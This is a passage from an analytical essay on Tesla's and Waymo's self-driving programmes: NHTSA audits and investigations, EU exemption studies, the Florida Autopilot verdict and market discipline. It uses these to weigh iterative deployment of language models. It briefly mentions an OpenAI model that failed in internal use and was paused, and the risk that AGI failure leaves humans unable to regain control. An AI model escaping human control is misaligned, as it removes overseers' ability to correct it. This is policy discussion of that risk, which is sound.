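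Tesla's experience fits the argument fairly well, even though the company expanded the loop to customers by making them the safety drivers. Their supervision let Tesla collect more miles, but Tesla still had to show that the car was safe without it. Six years after the beta began, owners' cars still needed supervision, while Waymo, with far fewer cars, provided more than 95% of American robotaxi rides, although the companies' sensors and service areas also differ. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo has called the plan of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", though Waymo is hardly a neutral judge.

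Narayanan and Kapoor extend the point to AI agents. A mistake in booking travel or serving a customer does much less harm than a crash, but enough that developers cannot simply let agents learn by trial and error in the real world. The argument is weaker where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. A developer can then let the model learn by trial and error privately, as with AlphaZero, and the model can become much more capable before the public uses it.

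### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI defends iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive imperfect models, on grounds similar to Tesla's. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how AI will develop. In the first, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, arrives in a sudden jump, and developers can only practise for it on weaker systems, treating them with more caution than they seem to need. In the second, which OpenAI now holds, AGI arrives through a series of gradually better systems, and developers can make each one safe by learning from the one before. The company argues that releasing models teaches it about safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and lets people benefit sooner.

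OpenAI associates the older view with GPT-2, a language model that it announced in 2019 and at first withheld for fear of malicious use. According to MindStudio's *What Is Iterative Deployment?*, OpenAI released progressively larger versions over the following months. Tesla also released its software in stages, but it began with a few drivers, while OpenAI began by letting anyone use a less capable model.

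A more recent episode offers better evidence for learning from use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving limited internal access to a model built for long tasks, which failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI says this reinforced the value of iterative deployment, and the episode does support the claim that use exposes failures that tests miss. However, the use was internal, which makes it more like Waymo's testing with trained drivers than Tesla's beta, and it gives no reason to think that the public had to be involved. The pause also shows that a company can deploy iteratively and still withdraw a model when it misbehaves.

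### Where language models differ from cars

Reimer and PAVE were talking only about cars, but their objection also applies to some uses of language models. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice has chosen to use it, like the Tesla driver, but the people a criminal targets with the same model in a scam or cyberattack have made no such choice. They may be anywhere in the world, so no single city or state can consent on their behalf.

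Some models are easier to withdraw than car software, although neither Tesla nor OpenAI makes this comparison. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access at once, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Tesla can change its cars' software remotely, but the update has to reach each car. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can keep their copies even if the developer later withdraws the model. The case for releasing a model in stages is therefore much stronger when the weights are public.

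Cars also have a known base rate of harm. Kalra and Paddock could begin with deaths per mile, which Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, puts at 1.19 per 100 million miles for 2024. General-purpose models have no equivalent measure. Developers would have to choose a unit, such as a conversation or a task, and find out about harms that victims may never connect with the model. Even a billion conversations without a catastrophe would show, by the method used for mileage, only that the rate was below about three per billion, with 95% confidence. A company handling a billion conversations a day could not rule out about three catastrophes a day on that evidence.

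The analogy between self-driving cars and language models is weakest when it comes to worst-case outcomes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who urges caution with the most capable models, wants driverless cars to spread faster. In *Advancements in Self-Driving Cars*, he complains that Waymo is growing by only 7% a month and says he would like the federal government to override restrictive state laws. He argues that Waymo's cars are "vastly safer than human drivers" and would give mobility to children and old people who cannot drive. His safety argument is about Waymo and does not vindicate Tesla's 2020 beta. He also tells readers to stop treating Musk's timelines as meaningful.

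These positions are consistent because Zvi rejects the comparison between driverless cars and AGI. Even if every Waymo suddenly accelerated and crashed, he argues, society could recover and engineers could correct the fault. A failure of AGI might kill too many people for anyone to correct it, or leave humans unable to regain control, so developers would have to get it right the first time. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on the more hopeful assumption that developers will encounter small failures before catastrophic ones, and that the small failures will resemble the catastrophic ones closely enough to learn from.

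## The 2026 Cybercab launch: do regulators, courts or competitors keep a company careful?

The Cybercab has no brake pedal, so its passengers cannot brake when the software makes a mistake, as owners who tested the FSD beta could. Tesla certified for itself that the car met federal safety standards and began selling rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day and announced it the next day.

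### The audit of the Cybercab

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 cars, although Tesla put only "a small number" into service at first. The agency is examining the data behind the certification and whether Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to a car without a driver.

A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla faced penalties of up to $139 million if it did not answer fully and truthfully. Some of the requests look hard to satisfy. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) points out that the federal brake standard requires "a foot control", and the Cybercab has none. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car, since carmakers may not disable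 required safety equipment.

Tesla would probably argue in its defence that rules written for human drivers do not bind a car that has no human driver. This is reasonable as engineering, because a pedal is useless if nobody is there to press it. The legal argument is weaker, because NHTSA insists that its existing standards remain in force until it finishes the eight changes it is working on. If it finishes soon, the Cybercab could become plainly legal without Tesla changing the car.

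Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October. Rivers reports that the public version of its answer is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. Tesla had also requested confidentiality in 2025, when NHTSA asked about its first robotaxis, and Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxi in Austin Last Month* (2025) noted that no public version of that response was available. EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reported that, as of 23 October, NHTSA had not announced that it had found a violation, and Tesla still planned to deliver Cybercabs to a few customers by the end of the year.

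Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had already tried Tesla's approach. In 2022 it certified its own car, which had no manual controls. After a standoff of about two years with NHTSA, it agreed to seek an exemption, which limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year (Axios, *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*, 2026). NHTSA (2026) invited public comment on the application and on what conditions to attach, and promised to publish its reasons for granting or refusing it. Zoox received approval in July (Stan, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, 2026).

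Tesla avoided the cap and the public comment, and launched about two months after Zoox's approval. Unless NHTSA rules against Tesla, other companies may conclude that asking for permission is a mistake. Even a strict ruling would leave open the larger safety question of how well the software drives, because the audit concerns only whether the car has the required equipment.

### The other federal investigations

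NHTSA's investigations of FSD address the driving more directly. The most advanced one concerns glare, fog and dust. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, and a concern that FSD does not detect when its cameras are impaired, or warns the driver only just before impact. Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in 2021. Tesla's own analysis found that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency thinks could have led to under-reporting.

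NHTSA upgraded this investigation in March 2026. Chakraborty (2026) reports that it now covers 3.2 million cars and has reached the stage required before the agency can seek a recall. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It gave Tesla six more weeks, until 23 September, for eight of its answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

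A second investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong side of the road. By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints and 14 crash reports that were potentially relevant. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. A third investigation concerns Tesla's late crash reports. *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (Condon, 2026) described all three as continuing in September.

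Newer cases are at an earlier stage. In June NHTSA opened an investigation after a Tesla hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told deputies he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). In October the agency began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, speed in school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes.

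These investigations show that NHTSA is paying attention but moves slowly. It opened the low-visibility case in October 2024, eleven months after the fatal crash, and was still collecting documents almost two years later. Tesla kept updating FSD throughout, so the agency is partly investigating software that Tesla has already replaced.

### Europe asks first

In Europe a carmaker needs approval before it sells a new type of car, and a driver-assistance system must meet a United Nations regulation, R171. Tesla says FSD cannot meet all of it, because a neural network trained to imitate good human driving does not fit rules written for predictable, rule-based software. So it has applied for exemptions under Article 39 of the European Union's approval law, which permits them for new technologies that are at least as safe.

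Tesla wants FSD to start manoeuvres without telling drivers to put their hands on the wheel, provided a camera can watch them. It also wants FSD to start manoeuvres when the car has detected an inattentive driver, and sometimes to exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic. Its supporting studies, which it published in an online dashboard called *Article 39*, rely entirely on the company's own evidence.

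The main study compares nearly 2 billion miles driven using FSD in 2025 to miles that people drove themselves in Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD, depending on the type of road. This is a better comparison than the usual one to all American drivers, because the cars are similar and Tesla separates highways from city streets.

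The weakness is that drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the results are not causal estimates. Selection alone could produce a difference of this size. Suppose that people crash once per million miles in easy conditions and four times in difficult ones, and that FSD makes no difference in either. If 90% of FSD miles are easy but only half of manual miles are, FSD will have 1.3 crashes per million miles and manual driving 2.5. FSD would appear 48% safer even though it prevented no crashes. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the real imbalance is close to that large.

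Tesla's data may also omit some of the worst crashes. Senator Markey's office argued in a letter to NHTSA that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Such omissions would bias the comparison only if they were more common with FSD than without, but they would make the absolute rates less reliable.

Tesla also tested FSD for 793,000 miles in eight European countries and reported no collisions caused by its performance. This is limited evidence of safety, because an ordinary American driver would have about a one-in-five chance of covering the same distance without a reported crash, based on Kalra and Paddock's figure of 190 per 100 million miles. Tesla employees were also supervising the system. On fixed routes through six cities, FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, and Tesla classed none of the roughly 77 failures as safety-critical.

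The studies of attention have the same flaw as the steering-wheel sensor in the Williston crash. Only 2.5% of lane changes followed a warning from Tesla's monitoring system, and Tesla infers from this that drivers were attentive, but the figure reflects only the inattention that the system detected. Tesla also found that over 90% of drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before changing lanes. That finding comes from its engineering vehicles in Europe, so it is weak evidence of how owners behave after more than a year of the same dull commute.

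Above all, these figures are for FSD with a driver. Tesla argues that judging FSD only by how it performs manoeuvres would be a "fundamental mischaracterization", because the driver's ability to take over is part of what makes it safe. That is a fair defence of a Level 2 system, but it also means Tesla cannot use the same results to show that the Cybercab is safe.

### Rules before release or after

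In 2023 Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, used the example of self-driving cars to argue that regulators should set limits on AI in advance. Learned systems fail in ways that are hard to predict, so waiting for the failures is risky. For a robotaxi, the limits might cover where it may drive, how fast and in what weather. The low-visibility crashes support her argument, but a rule against driving in heavy glare is useful only if the car can detect the glare, and NHTSA doubts that it can.

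An essay from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues instead that rules should be based on real-world results rather than speculative fears. RAND's estimates of the lives lost to delay partly support this. But a policy based on results needs results that outsiders can see. Tesla has made its answers about the Cybercab confidential, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records. Anyone persuaded by R Street should therefore want Tesla to disclose much more than it does now.

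The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (not the reporter cited above) uses Tesla to argue that governments should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the size of models. Some laws impose duties on developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Such a threshold would be of little use for cars, because the same software can assist the driver in an owner's car or drive a taxi with no driver, and the danger depends on how it is used.

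Regulating by use works well for cars because a car has one main use, and the authorities know who makes it and who operates it. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may never learn about some of them. Rules on medical advice or hiring would not stop a criminal from using the model to attack computer networks. A model's size is a crude measure of that danger, but a regulator can check it before release, when nobody yet knows how people will use the model. The two kinds of rule deal with different risks, and Tesla's record is evidence only about rules on use.

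### What a safety case would add

In a safety case, a company argues that its system is safe enough for a stated use, instead of only declaring that it meets a list of standards. The company breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, and a reviewer looks for gaps.

The main claim in a safety case for the Cybercab might be that the car injures people no more often than human drivers do on the same Austin streets. Tesla would then have to show, among other things, that the car obeys school-zone limits, recognises when glare has blinded its cameras, and stops safely when nobody aboard can steer. Having a legal brake system doesn't establish any of this, and a car with a convincing safety case could still break the rule about the foot control.

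A frontier model developer might claim that its model will not enable a novice to build a biological weapon. The developer could support this with tests showing that the model lacks the knowledge or that its safeguards block the relevant requests. A reviewer would ask whether the testers had tried hard enough to get dangerous answers, and whether the safeguards would still work if someone stole or copied the model. This claim is harder to support than the one about Austin because there is no record of ordinary failures from which to estimate the rate of catastrophic ones.

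Tesla describes several of its European studies as an "overall safety case". The studies are advocacy, but they set out specific claims, the evidence for each and some of the limitations, all of which critics can examine. Tesla produced them for regulators who could refuse approval. A reviewer's power to reject a safety case probably matters more than the requirement to write one, and the reviewer would also need to reconsider the case after major software updates.

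### The Florida verdict

Courts act later still, but they can force a company to pay damages and produce evidence. In April 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot engaged ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

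On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put the victims' losses at $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. In 2017, nineteen months before the crash, the NTSB had recommended restricting such systems to suitable roads.

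The lawyers also accused Tesla of withholding data that the car had recorded around the time of the crash. An expert they hired recovered it. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not known the data was there. Whichever account is right, the families needed a lawsuit and a forensic specialist to get the data.

Tesla said it would appeal the verdict. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn it, which left Tesla to take its case to a federal appeals court.

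The verdict is some evidence that courts can discipline a company, particularly because Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. But the damages are about 0.25% of Tesla's 2024 revenue, and more than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, during which Tesla released the FSD beta and opened its taxi service. Tesla also won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. Many other cases never reach a jury. In 2024 Tesla settled, for an undisclosed sum, the suit over the California death that the NTSB had partly blamed on Autopilot.

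Courts may restrain Tesla more as its cars become driverless. In Florida the jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver, and a Cybercab has no driver to share the blame. Sharing blame with drivers also gives Tesla a financial reason to keep "Supervised" in the name of the software it sells to owners.

### Does the safest company win?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in April 2025 that competition can reward caution. They compared Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla and concluded that the safer companies had done better in the market, though Tesla's outcome was still undecided. They contrasted robotaxis, whose crashes are easy to trace to a company, with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm such as a teenager's depression to one company's product.

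| Company | Safety record | What happened to the business | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 | Sold its self-driving unit in 2020 | High costs, and a pandemic that cut demand for rides |
| Cruise | A car dragged a pedestrian in 2023 | General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 | High costs, and a suspension by California |
| Waymo | Two deaths in 200 million miles by February 2026 | Provides most American robotaxi rides | An early start and a rich parent company |
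| Tesla | Several open federal investigations | Large sales of supervised software, small taxi service | A profitable business selling cars |

The pattern is real but weak, because only three of the four outcomes were settled, and the safest of three companies would come first one time in three even if safety had nothing to do with success. Narayanan and Kapoor also left out Argo AI, which had no crash comparable to Uber's or Cruise's but closed in 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it.

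Cruise is also a doubtful example of market discipline. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. The cars came off the road because of that suspension, not because customers switched to a safer competitor. If the suspension ruined Cruise, the case shows that regulators can punish carelessness, but competition alone might not have.

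Tesla is the hardest case for the theory that competition keeps companies careful. Its shares fell about 6% the day after the Cybercab launch, but Stan attributes the drop to both the audit and a disappointing update about the car. Buyers have kept using FSD despite years of investigations. They may think the benefits outweigh the risk, or they may not know the risk, since the crash records are redacted. If they don't know the risk, competition can't reward safety, because they can't tell which product is safer.

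### Waymo and Tesla today

Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 robotaxis in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses, which gives a rough idea of its fleet a year ago. Tesla's current fleet is harder to count. In September, NHTSA used an estimate of 1,000 for Cybercabs alone, and in October it used the same figure for Cybercabs and Model Y robotaxis together. Neither estimate shows how many cars carry passengers on a given day. Tesla's billions of miles don't help in a comparison with Waymo, because almost all come from supervised cars.

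The companies also disagree about how to build the software. In an end-to-end system, one neural network turns camera images into driving decisions, without separate stages designed by engineers to recognise objects and plan a route around them. In August 2026, Waymo argued against relying on such systems. The general worry is that an end-to-end system can improve quickly and still be hard to check, because engineers cannot easily tell whether it failed to detect a pedestrian or detected one and responded badly.

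Tesla answers that good driving depends on judgements that nobody can write down as rules. Ashok Elluswamy, its director of AI, has given the example of choosing between driving through a deep puddle and briefly entering the oncoming lane. A network trained on human driving can learn such trade-offs, and it does not lose information between stages.

Waymo's lead does not settle this argument, because the two companies also use different sensors. Waymo's cars have cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. The low-visibility crashes are evidence about that choice of sensors, and an end-to-end network could use radar too. Both companies carry passengers in Austin, so it should be possible to compare their injuries per driverless mile there if Tesla publishes its driverless mileage in the city and the details of its crashes.
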